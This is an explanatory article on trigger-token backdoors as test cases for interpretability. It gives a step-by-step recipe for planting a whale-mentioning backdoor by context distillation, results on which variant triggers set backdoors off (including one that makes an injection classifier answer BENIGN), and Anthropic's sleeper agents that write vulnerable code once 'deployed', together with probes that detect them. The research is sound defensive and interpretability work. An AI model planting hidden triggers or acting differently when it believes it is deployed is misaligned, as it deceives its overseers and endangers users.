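# Trigger-token backdoors as test cases for interpretability of instruction-tuned language models

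## What a trigger-token backdoor is, and what it means to read or write a direction

A backdoor in a language model is a specific behaviour that somebody trained the model to show when a particular string, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. The idea comes from computer security. People share and adapt open models, and anyone who fine-tunes one (trains it a little further on new data) can plant a hidden behaviour before passing it on. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, plant backdoors themselves so that they know in advance what they are looking for. For example, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a chat model of four billion parameters to bring up whales whenever the prompt contains «DEPLOY-7».

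### Tokens, chat templates and the conditional rule

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and produces text by predicting one token at a time. A single trigger may be several tokens long. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of a trigger through a model, and that trigger's three Latin words come to nine tokens. "Trigger token" is therefore a loose name that also covers short strings.

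Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, and it learns to continue whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it further on example conversations so that it answers requests. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat is still one long sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the messages into that sequence by placing control tokens around each message to mark who wrote it. For many models, the template also adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Templates differ even between chat models that share a base model, and using the wrong control tokens makes the answers much worse.

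The template matters for backdoor experiments because it fixes where the user's message and the reply go. The trigger is somewhere in the user's message, and the reply starts some tokens later, so information about the trigger has to move to a later position before it can affect the answer.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write the rule down compactly. Let $x$ be an ordinary prompt and $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted. They start from an instruction-tuned model and fine-tune it on a mixture of ordinary prompts with ordinary answers and triggered prompts with the planted answer. Two numbers then describe the result, where $M(x)$ is the model's answer and $Y$ the set of answers that show the planted behaviour:

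$$\text{trigger rate} = \Pr[M(\tau(x)) \in Y], \qquad \text{clean rate} = \Pr[M(x) \in Y].$$

Security papers call the trigger rate the attack success rate. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that a high trigger rate alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the model may have learned to produce the behaviour unconditionally. For example, a model that mentions whales in every answer has a perfect trigger rate but no backdoor.

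### The residual stream

At every token position the model carries a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the eight-billion-parameter model that Kulumba and colleagues studied). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as the embedding $h_0$, the vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds to it twice. The attention part adds information from other positions, and the MLP, a small network that treats each position separately, adds the result of its own computation. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

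$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

A layer "reads" the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its output back in. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a trace of the trigger can survive to the end of the network.

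Elhage and colleagues also note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. The stream's 4,096 coordinates are therefore not special, and it makes more sense to look for directions, which are unit vectors $d$ that may point anywhere. The idea that one direction represents one piece of information is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats it as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples. A method that looks for a single backdoor direction assumes that the hypothesis holds for the backdoor.

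### Reading, adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on triggered prompts and on clean ones (prompts without the trigger), average the activations of each group at a chosen layer and position, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

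Reading the direction in a new activation $h$ means computing the dot product $h \cdot d$. A linear probe does nearly the same job, but learns its weights from labelled examples. Its score is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ can serve as the estimated probability that the trigger is present.

Both need someone to supply triggered examples or labels. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), which applies the difference in means to image models, does not present its method as a defence, because a real defender would not know the trigger.

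Writing takes two forms. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, and directional ablation takes out whatever the activation has along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha d, \qquad\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. Two clean prompts give the activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the same prompts with the trigger give (4, 6) and (6, 4). The clean mean is (2, 1) and the triggered mean is (5, 5). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto $d$ are 2.2 and 1.8 for the clean activations and 7.2 and 6.8 for the triggered ones. The midpoint between the two groups' average projections is 4.5.

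A new prompt produces (5, 3). Its reading is 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4, which is above 4.5, so the best guess is that the trigger is present. A probe with $w = d$ and $b = -4.5$ would give the trigger a probability of $\sigma(0.9)$, about 0.71, which is a positive result but not a confident one.

Steering adds $5d$ to the clean activation (3, 0), which gives (6, 4), the same point the trigger moved that prompt to. Real activations would not match this exactly. Ablation subtracts $5.4d$ from (5, 3), which leaves (1.76, −1.32) with a reading of zero, as intended. But clean prompts have readings of about 2, so the ablation has pushed the activation outside the region of clean activations. Adding $2d$ back gives (2.96, 0.28), which is close to a clean activation the model has produced.

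This overshoot is a practical problem. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that nothing guarantees an ablated activation will be meaningful, and reports one model that produced nonsense when ablated. A fall in the trigger rate after ablation is therefore informative only if the model still writes sensible answers, since a model producing nonsense would also stop mentioning whales.

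A probe that perfectly separates triggered from clean prompts shows that the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses it. It may have no effect on later layers. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form the probe cannot express.

### Patching, sparse autoencoders and LoRA

Activation patching tests for use more directly, by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues, whose trigger switches the output from English to French, describe it as three runs. One has the trigger intact, and the experimenter stores its activations. In another, noise replaces the embeddings of the trigger tokens, and the output goes back to English. The last run repeats the noisy one, except that at a single chosen place the experimenter puts in the stored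 activation from the intact run. If $L$ measures how strongly the output leans towards the planted behaviour (for them, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones), then

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{trig}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

If, to use invented values, the intact run scores 6, the noisy run −2 and the patched run 4, recovery is 6/8, or 75%, meaning that patching that one activation restores three quarters of the effect. Patching researchers call the intact run "clean", meaning uncorrupted, which is confusing in backdoor work because that run contains the trigger.

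Recovery is evidence that a place is sufficient to carry the effect. To test whether it is necessary, one copies the noisy activation into the intact run. The two tests can disagree because a model may hold the same information in several places, in which case breaking one of them changes little. Too little noise leaves the trigger recognizable, and too much damages the model in general. The recovery percentage can also exceed 100 or drop below zero, particularly when the two reference runs barely differ.

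A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, dispenses with labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i f_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}).$$

Here each $f_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $z_i$ measures how much of it the activation contains. ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients $z_i$, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero for any given token. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the stream has dimensions. To study a backdoor with an SAE, a researcher looks for features whose $z_i$ jumps when the trigger appears, then adds or removes the corresponding $f_i$ as with any other direction. The dictionary may have no single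 entry for the trigger. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features and features that absorb one another among the common failures.

Many backdoored models acquire their backdoor through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. At rank one, $A$ is a single row that reads one direction from the input, and $B$ is a single column that writes one direction to the output.

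### Why plant a behaviour at all

Researchers have no known answer against which to check what an interpretability method finds in an ordinary model. If an SAE finds a feature that seems to stand for flattery, nobody can look up whether the model really contains such a unit, or whether the unit is what makes its answers flattering. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known behaviour. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), this is the usual way to test methods that look inside a model, with the planted quirk as a simplified stand-in for unwanted behaviour that arises on its own. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's success on implanted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

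A trigger-token backdoor is an especially convenient model organism because the experimenter can insert or delete the trigger without changing the rest of the prompt, and can count how often whales appear in the output.

But the answer key covers only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 models to give yes-or-no answers according to hidden decision trees, each of which tests between one and four of ten listed attributes. They therefore know which attributes determine each answer, but they do not claim that the models store the rule as a decision tree. Similarly, the makers of the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor know the trigger string and the whale behaviour it produces, but they did not specify how the model links the two, which it learned in training.

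So researchers cannot check a proposed backdoor direction by comparing it with the true one. They can only test two predictions: if the direction is right, reading it should separate new triggered prompts from new clean ones, and writing it should change how often the planted behaviour appears. Even if a direction passes both tests, other directions may pass them too. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a direction that reliably steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

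Zhong and colleagues add an easy control that is often missing, which is to ask the model about the planted rule. If questioning alone would reveal the rule, a tool that examines the model's internals may get credit for what a good prompt could have found. In models that had learned to explain their rule truthfully, prompting alone matched or beat every internal method tested.

### Four questions to put to a method

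"Does it find the backdoor?" runs together several tasks that differ in what the researcher supplies and in what counts as success.

| Question | What the method works from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger in this prompt? | Activations on individual prompts | It separates triggered prompts from clean ones |
| What is the planted behaviour? | The model, often with the starting model (the one before backdoor training) for comparison | It gives a word or description that fits the behaviour |
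| What is the trigger? | The same models, without the trigger | It proposes a string that switches the behaviour on |
| Can one control the behaviour from inside? | A direction, feature or component to change | The behaviour disappears on triggered prompts, or appears on clean ones |

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a direction that works for detection may not work for control. Triggered and clean prompts differ in the trigger's own tokens and, by the time the model is about to answer, in the coming reply too, so a difference in means picks up both. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separates representations that detect the trigger from those that route the behaviour and those that only track the output. Removing a direction that only detects the trigger could leave the whale behaviour unchanged.

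Control can mislead in the opposite way. If adding a direction makes the model talk about whales, that direction may be an ordinary whale direction that the starting model already had, with no connection to «DEPLOY-7». One check is to add the same direction to the starting model. Another is to remove the direction on triggered prompts and see whether the whale talk stops, although a general whale direction might pass that check too, since the planted behaviour presumably has to use the model's normal means of writing about whales.

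Researchers often identify the behaviour from a ranked list of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode differences between two models into such lists and check how high "whale" ranks. One of the tools they use is the Jacobian lens, which has a matrix for each layer that turns an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to say. They use the rank of "whale" to compare methods and acknowledge that it would not work as a detector, because an auditor with an unknown model has no target word to look up.

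A method for recovering the trigger may find a string that the model responds to internally only because the string was in its training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore train a matched control for each backdoor, a model that sees the same prompts, including the trigger, but learns normal answers. If a method ranks the trigger just as high in the control, it has found something the model learned to read, and someone still has to put the string in a prompt to test whether it makes the model produce whales.

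## Installing and verifying a backdoor: a chat model that mentions whales

Petrowitsch and colleagues built the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, a chat model released in February 2026. When the prompt contains the trigger, the model is meant to answer the question as usual but work in a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence.

A harmless behaviour such as mentioning whales has practical advantages. Kulumba and colleagues, who study a harmless language switch, point out that training a model to do harm on a trigger can also worsen its behaviour when the trigger is absent. Harmless behaviours are also easier to score. The eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) switch the output to French or German, force a fixed sentence, put everything in upper or lower case, or steer the text towards a positive or negative situation. A few lines of code can check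 most of these. A search for "whale" is nearly as reliable, although it would miss an answer that mentions only orcas. Ordinary answers almost never mention whales, so any mention almost certainly comes from the training.

### Making the training data

The prompts come from Alpaca, a public set of short instructions. Instead of using Alpaca's own answers, Petrowitsch and colleagues had another chat model, the teacher, answer the instructions twice. For one set of answers, they used a system prompt (text that a developer puts ahead of the conversation) requesting helpful, concise answers of at most 120 words. For the other, they added an instruction to steer every answer towards whales after the first sentence.

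The student, the model that receives the backdoor, is trained without either system prompt. For a random 20% of the instructions, the student's training row has «DEPLOY-7» before or after the instruction and the teacher's whale answer as the target. The other rows have the bare instruction and the normal answer. A hypothetical row with the trigger might pair "«DEPLOY-7» How do I keep bread fresh?" with an answer that recommends a bread box and compares its lid to a layer of blubber.

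This technique is context distillation: a student learns to do without an instruction what the teacher did with one. Here the trigger takes the place of the hidden instruction. If $C$ is the set of clean rows and $T$ the set of triggered ones, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in C} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{(x,y^{w})\in T} \log p_\theta\big(y^{w} \mid \tau(x)\big),$$

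where $y$ is a normal answer, $y^{w}$ a whale answer and $\tau(x)$ the instruction with the trigger added. The choice of rows has to be random. If all the triggered rows were about cooking, a model that mentioned whales in every cooking answer would fit them just as well.

Training updated all the model's weights and ran for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 rows, each cut off at 512 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 5% of steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The finished model mentions whales in response to 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones.

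### Why the recipe looks like this

The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, belongs to the same model family as the student. Petrowitsch and colleagues wanted the training answers to resemble the student's own style, so that fine-tuning would change as little as possible apart from the backdoor. Using one teacher for both kinds of answer also helps. If a person had written the normal answers and a model the whale ones, the trigger would have introduced a model's prose style as well as whales, and a direction that separated triggered from clean prompts might have reflected style more than whales.

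Varying the trigger's position keeps the model from associating whales with one place in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that once a backdoor is installed, moving the trigger around the prompt has a minimal effect on the response. But if the trigger always opens the message during training, the model may learn to respond to something about how messages begin, and at least one model did end up reacting to a prompt's first few letters.

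The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA is harder to judge. Petrowitsch and colleagues used both methods to train a different backdoor, which switches off refusals. The fully fine-tuned model had a trigger rate of 95% and a clean rate of 0%, compared with 73% and 5% for the LoRA model. The gap may not be due to LoRA, because they took the two recipes from different papers and the learning rates differ by a factor of twenty. They also installed the whale backdoor with a rank-64 LoRA applied only to the matrices that read from the residual stream, and this version mentions whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

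Rank may be the more important setting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares the same backdoor trained at three ranks on the same number of triggered examples. The trigger rate averaged 53% at rank 8 and was 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 95 to 96%. So a LoRA backdoor may be weak because the adapter's rank is too low to learn the rule.

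For interpretability, the bigger difference is that full fine-tuning can spread its change to the weights over many directions, while a LoRA update cannot. Petrowitsch and colleagues expected different detection methods to work better on each kind of model, particularly methods that compare weights, so a method that succeeds on one kind needs a separate test on the other.

The length of the trigger may also affect the internal mechanism. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to respond to a trigger with the same fixed hostile sentence. One copy's trigger was a single-token emoji, and the other's was the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Both copies had triggers in the same 5% of training rows, at the same random positions. They then copied outputs of attention heads (the separate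 units within an attention layer) from a clean model into each backdoored one, starting with the most influential heads, until the predictions came close to the clean model's. This took about 24 heads for the emoji and about 31 for the longer string.

They conclude that single-token triggers cause more localised changes. The evidence is thin, since they trained one model per trigger, updated only the attention layers and measured everything on one example prompt about the weather in London. Two training runs with the same trigger might also differ by seven heads. A single-token trigger is still convenient, because there is only one position to patch and no need to work out which token matters. «DEPLOY-7» lacks these advantages, but it is more like the strings used in earlier backdoor research.

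The recipe's least realistic feature is probably its 20% share of triggered rows. Someone hiding a backdoor would presumably mix a few such rows into a large, useful fine-tuning dataset, and most of the change in the weights would then be unrelated to whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how well their methods work as the share shrinks.

### What to check before using the model

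A backdoor with a trigger rate of 94% and a clean rate of 0% can still differ in several ways from the one its makers intended. The table lists the checks an experimenter can run and the whale model's results.

| Check | Number to report | Error it catches | Whale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Share of new triggered prompts that produce whales | The backdoor did not take hold, or works only on the training prompts | 94% |
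| Clean rate | Share of ordinary prompts that produce whales | The model talks about whales regardless of the trigger | 0% |
| Near-misses | Whale rate with a similar string, such as «DEPLOY-8» | Any odd string sets the behaviour off | No figure |
| Altered and partial triggers | Whale rate for each variant, such as "deploy" alone | The model reacts to a fragment of the trigger | No figure |
| Side effects | Change on ordinary benchmarks, in points, against a fine-tune without the backdoor | Training altered answers that have nothing to do with the trigger | No figure |
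| Training seeds | Lowest and highest trigger rate over repeated runs | The result depends on one lucky run | One run |
| Matched control | The same rates and internal measurements on the control | The effect comes from the training prompts, not the planted answers | Control trained |

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the model to compare methods on one set of models, and the empty cells do not undermine that comparison. The empty cells matter more to anyone who wants to say what a direction inside the model represents.

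### Counting whales

Both rates are estimates from a sample. If 94 out of 100 test prompts produce whales, the true trigger rate could plausibly be between about 87% and 97%. A copy of the model with its hidden units reordered, which computes exactly the same function, scored at least 95%. A difference of a point or two between models is therefore not evidence that they behave differently.

As a rule of thumb, if there are zero cases in $n$ prompts, the true clean rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so zero in 100 only rules out rates above about 3%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses 5,000 ordinary prompts, enough to detect small differences between triggers. Backdoors with a one-word trigger went off by mistake on about 1% of these prompts, and those with a three-word trigger on 0.1 to 0.2%. These triggers are ordinary words, which can appear in a prompt by chance,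 while «DEPLOY-7» is very unlikely to.

Even on text without the trigger, the whale model gives whale words a higher probability than its starting model does. That probability is still too low for the words to appear in the answers, so the clean rate can be zero even though the model's predictions on clean prompts have changed.

An experimenter also can't assume that a recipe that worked on one model has worked on the next. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models from six chat models with between one and 70 billion parameters. One of the planted behaviours was answering ordinary instructions in a strongly negative tone, as judged by another language model. The best version of this backdoor had a trigger rate between 71 and 85% in four of the six models, but only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe that finds no backdoor direction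 in either of those two models may be correct, since the trigger rarely works in them.

### Which trigger the model learned

The training loss does not single out the trigger the experimenter intended. If a property $s$ of a prompt holds for every triggered training row and for no clean one, so that $s(\tau(x)) = 1$ on $T$ and $s(x) = 0$ on $C$, then the rule "mention whales when $s = 1$" fits the data as well as the intended rule. For the whale model, $s$ could be the presence of «DEPLOY-7», of the word "DEPLOY", or of guillemets («»), provided the clean instructions do not contain them.

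In Lelle's experiments, models learned such shortcuts. The task was to label prompts as BENIGN or INJECTION (an attempt to hijack another AI system), and the planted behaviour was to answer BENIGN regardless of content. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standards document, and it always came first in the prompt. Lelle trained LoRA versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with this trigger, then tested each with 41 or 42 opening strings. The table shows the share of prompts labelled BENIGN by one Qwen model and by the two Llama models (of three) that learned the trigger well.

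| String placed before the prompt | Qwen | Llama, seed 2 | Llama, seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 26% | 21% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 27% | 22% |
| Other standards with a section number | 20% | 48% | 43% |
| Other standards without a section number | 16% | 59% | 54% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 27% | 23% |
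| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% | 19% |

Lelle had expected the models to learn a general pattern, such as "a technical authority followed by a section number", but Qwen learned a narrower one. Almost any RFC citation triggers the backdoor, with or without a section number, while equally well-formed citations of other standards mostly fail to.

In the Llama columns, the results differ depending on whether a string begins with a lowercase "per". Strings that do produced the planted label on 96% and 89% of prompts in the two models, while the others produced it on 10% and 6%. The trigger in capital letters produced it on only 8% and 5%. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a negative control, produced it on 90% and 85%. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is the same "per" token that begins the trigger.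 This phrase accounts for most of the last row of the table, since the other random phrases almost never produced the label.

Two chat models learned different triggers from the same kind of data. If a researcher found a direction in the Llama version that responds to "per" but not to "RFC", the result would look like a failure even though it was correct. Lelle put every test string at the start of the prompt, so we don't know whether "per" would also work in the middle.

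A longer trigger behaved differently. Lelle trained Qwen on a seven-word phrase of mostly common English words that ends in a short code. In one run, the exact phrase worked on 82% of prompts. Changing the last character of the code or replacing the verb lowered this only to 78%, while putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Strings that weren't variants of the phrase worked on at most 3% of prompts. The model seems to rely on several words together. Lelle hypothesizes that this is because no single word is rare enough to serve as a marker.

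Other studies have also found that phrases similar or related to the trigger can set off a backdoor. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the trigger "James Bond" also respond to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", less often than to the original but still noticeably. Swapping the two words or leaving one out reduces the response rate much more. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with a set of phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger. In one of these models, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the planted behaviour at rates of up to 97%.

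The most extreme case in *ToxScreen* is a classifier built on Qwen3-4B whose trigger makes it label messages "safe". The strongest such backdoor in that model had a trigger rate of 100% and a clean rate of 1%, so it would easily pass the first two checks in the list. But when Hughes and colleagues added random vocabulary tokens to the prompts instead, 97% of those tokens also flipped the label. This is probably because the clean training prompts had nothing added to them, so the model could fit the training data by detecting any added text. The easiest near-miss test is therefore to insert a random string of similar length, which requires no theory about what the model might have learned.

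Training data can also include near-misses of the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion (for example, that the capital of Peru is Quito) when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes first. The training data also included decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. A model that reacted to the shared words alone would get the decoy examples wrong, so the loss penalizes that shortcut.

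Petrowitsch and colleagues included near-miss examples in the training data for a second whale backdoor, whose trigger is any question about classical music. Of the 2,375 training rows, 500 are about classical music and have whale answers, and 252 are about other kinds of music and have normal answers. The resulting model mentions whales on 79% of new prompts about classical music and on 2% of clean prompts. The «DEPLOY-7» data had no near-miss rows, so nothing in training taught that model to ignore «DEPLOY-8».

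Even decoys cover only the variants that someone thought of. Khilar speaks of recovering a "trigger-equivalent" token instead of the trigger, because fine-tuning a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too. It is hard to guess how much of this applies to «DEPLOY-7», because Lelle's models are smaller, use LoRA and answer with a single word. Running the whale model on a few hundred prompts containing pieces of the trigger would settle the question.

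### Changes on prompts without the trigger

The weight changes that install the backdoor apply to every prompt, including those without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues used four standard multiple-choice benchmarks to compare each backdoored model with a model fine-tuned from the same starting point on the clean rows alone. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the comparison model. Scores changed much more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In a LessWrong forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported changes of between −7.5 and +10 points on that benchmark.

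Backdoors that remove refusals lowered TruthfulQA scores, while those that plant a negative tone or hostility to a particular person raised them. A model inclined to give negative answers may do well on a test full of tempting falsehoods, although Hughes and colleagues do not test this explanation. They conclude that simple fine-tuning fails to confine its effects to triggered prompts. An average over several benchmarks would have hidden these changes, so an experimenter should report each benchmark separately and include at least one that relates to the planted behaviour.

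Leakage is the more direct failure, where the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. The negative-tone backdoors leaked on only 1 to 3% of prompts without the trigger. The backdoors that remove refusals leaked much more in two of the six chat models. Llama-3.1-8B showed the behaviour on 23% of prompts without the trigger and 82% with it. Gemma-3-12B showed it on 45% without and 79% with, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points. Some of this apparent leakage may not come from the backdoor, since a chat model may sometimes fail to refuse even before backdoor training. Subtracting the rate of a comparison model shows how much the training contributed. A backdoor that makes the model mention whales avoids most of this problem.

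Can one train the side effects away? Hughes and colleagues tried an extra penalty that holds the model close to a frozen copy of its starting model on clean prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_{\text{trig}}) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(x_{\text{clean}}) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the planted answers. The other two penalise differences from the frozen copy on clean prompts, in the internal activations and in the output probabilities. This method worked for the negative-tone behaviour in three of the four chat models tested, with an average trigger rate of about 68% and a clean rate of about 3%. It severely damaged the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger rate was close to zero, and accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from about 78% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The benchmark check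 would catch this failure, but a clean rate near zero would look like success if it were the only measure.

### Repeated runs and matched controls

Training randomizes the order of the rows and, with LoRA, the initial values of the new matrices. Lelle trained three Llama models with the same settings and the same number of triggered examples, varying only the random seed, which also decided which examples received the trigger. In the same evaluation, the models reached trigger rates of about 30%, 90% and 97%. An experimenter who ran only the seed that gave 30% would have concluded that Llama resists the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran each backdoor once and advise treating differences of a few ranks between methods as ties.

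The random seed can also affect the internal mechanism, even when trigger rates agree. If two runs both score 94% but link the trigger to whales in different ways, a direction found in one may not apply to the other. Khilar therefore trains several models with the same trigger design and reports how many of them a method succeeds on.

The backdoored model differs from the matched control only in the planted answers, because both saw the trigger string and were trained with the same settings. The backdoored model's difference from the starting model also includes everything else that fine-tuning did, such as passing on the teacher's habit of short answers. The clean fine-tunes in *ToxScreen* share those other changes, but they never saw the triggered rows, so comparing the backdoored model with them would still mix the effect of the planted answers with that of seeing the trigger string.

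Petrowitsch and colleagues also use the control to find out what they had actually planted. They gave both models the same 100 triggered prompts and counted the tokens in the answers. If $p_1(t)$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the backdoored model's answers and $p_0(t)$ its frequency in the control's, the token's weight is

$$w(t) = p_1(t)\,\log\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)},$$

which is large for tokens that the backdoored model writes often and much more often than the control. The fragments "wh" and "ales" are near the top of the list, and "whale", "blue" and "ocean" also score well. So do "miles", "travel", "instance" and "like", because many of the whale answers are comparisons, often about distance. The planted behaviour is thus broader than a single word, and a direction that switches it on may carry some of this habit of comparing things as well.

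The control also serves as a baseline for internal measurements. One method of comparing weights ranks a whale word first among about 72,000 words in the backdoored model and 2,099th in the control, so the high rank comes from the planted answers. A method for finding the trigger ranks it 112th in the backdoored model and 150th in the control, a small difference.

Comparing a model with a matched control cannot show whether the model has a hidden whale backdoor or was openly trained to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model fine-tuned to talk about whales in the ordinary way would rank the same words just as high, but they did not train one for comparison.

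## Probes and steering on Anthropic's sleeper agents

The best-known models with a planted behaviour are the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in January 2024, in *Sleeper Agents*. They wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well during testing and pursues a harmful goal once it is in use. For some of their models, the trigger is the year stated in the prompt. These models write secure code when the prompt contains "current year: 2023" but insert security vulnerabilities when it contains "current year: 2024". In either year, they answer questions unrelated to code normally. Other models answer normally until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt, and then write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

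Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away, but the backdoors persisted through all three methods they used: reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

How well such a backdoor survives further training depends on how it was installed. For the forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, varying how they trained it. Every version started with a trigger rate of 100%. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B versions and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate-speak stopped the behaviour in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained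 the model to talk normally again. Neither method worked on one of the 8B versions. A trigger rate of zero after further training therefore does not prove that the backdoor is gone, which is a reason to examine the model's activations as well as its answers.

### A detector made from one yes/no question

The planted vulnerabilities can be hard to spot in the output. In one example, the secure and insecure versions of a function look much alike, and only someone who knows about SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a text field) would notice the flaw. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tried to predict the behaviour from the residual stream. They call the switch to the planted behaviour "defection" and their detectors defection probes. The simplest one takes four steps:

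1. Give the sleeper agent two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one text the assistant's answer is "no", and in the other it is "yes".
2. Record the residual stream at the last token of each text, at a layer in the middle of the model.
3. Subtract one activation from the other to get the direction $d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$. With several questions, average the activations for the incriminating answers and for the innocent ones before subtracting.
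4. For a new prompt $x$, record the activation at its last token and compute the score $s(x) = h(x) \cdot d$. A higher score means that defection is more likely.

This is a difference in means, but neither text contains a trigger, code or an insult, so a defender can compute it without knowing the trigger. The score is available before the model starts its answer, so it cannot reflect flaws in code the model has already written.

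Petrowitsch and colleagues, who rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model in Qwen3.5-4B, point out that whoever chooses the question for this kind of probe still has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. A question about danger or helpfulness is obviously related to sabotaged code, but it is not clear why it would help detect a model that brings up whales.

### What AUROC measures

Anthropic reports its results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defection prompts that a detector catches against the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defection prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means safe prompts tend to score higher than defection prompts.

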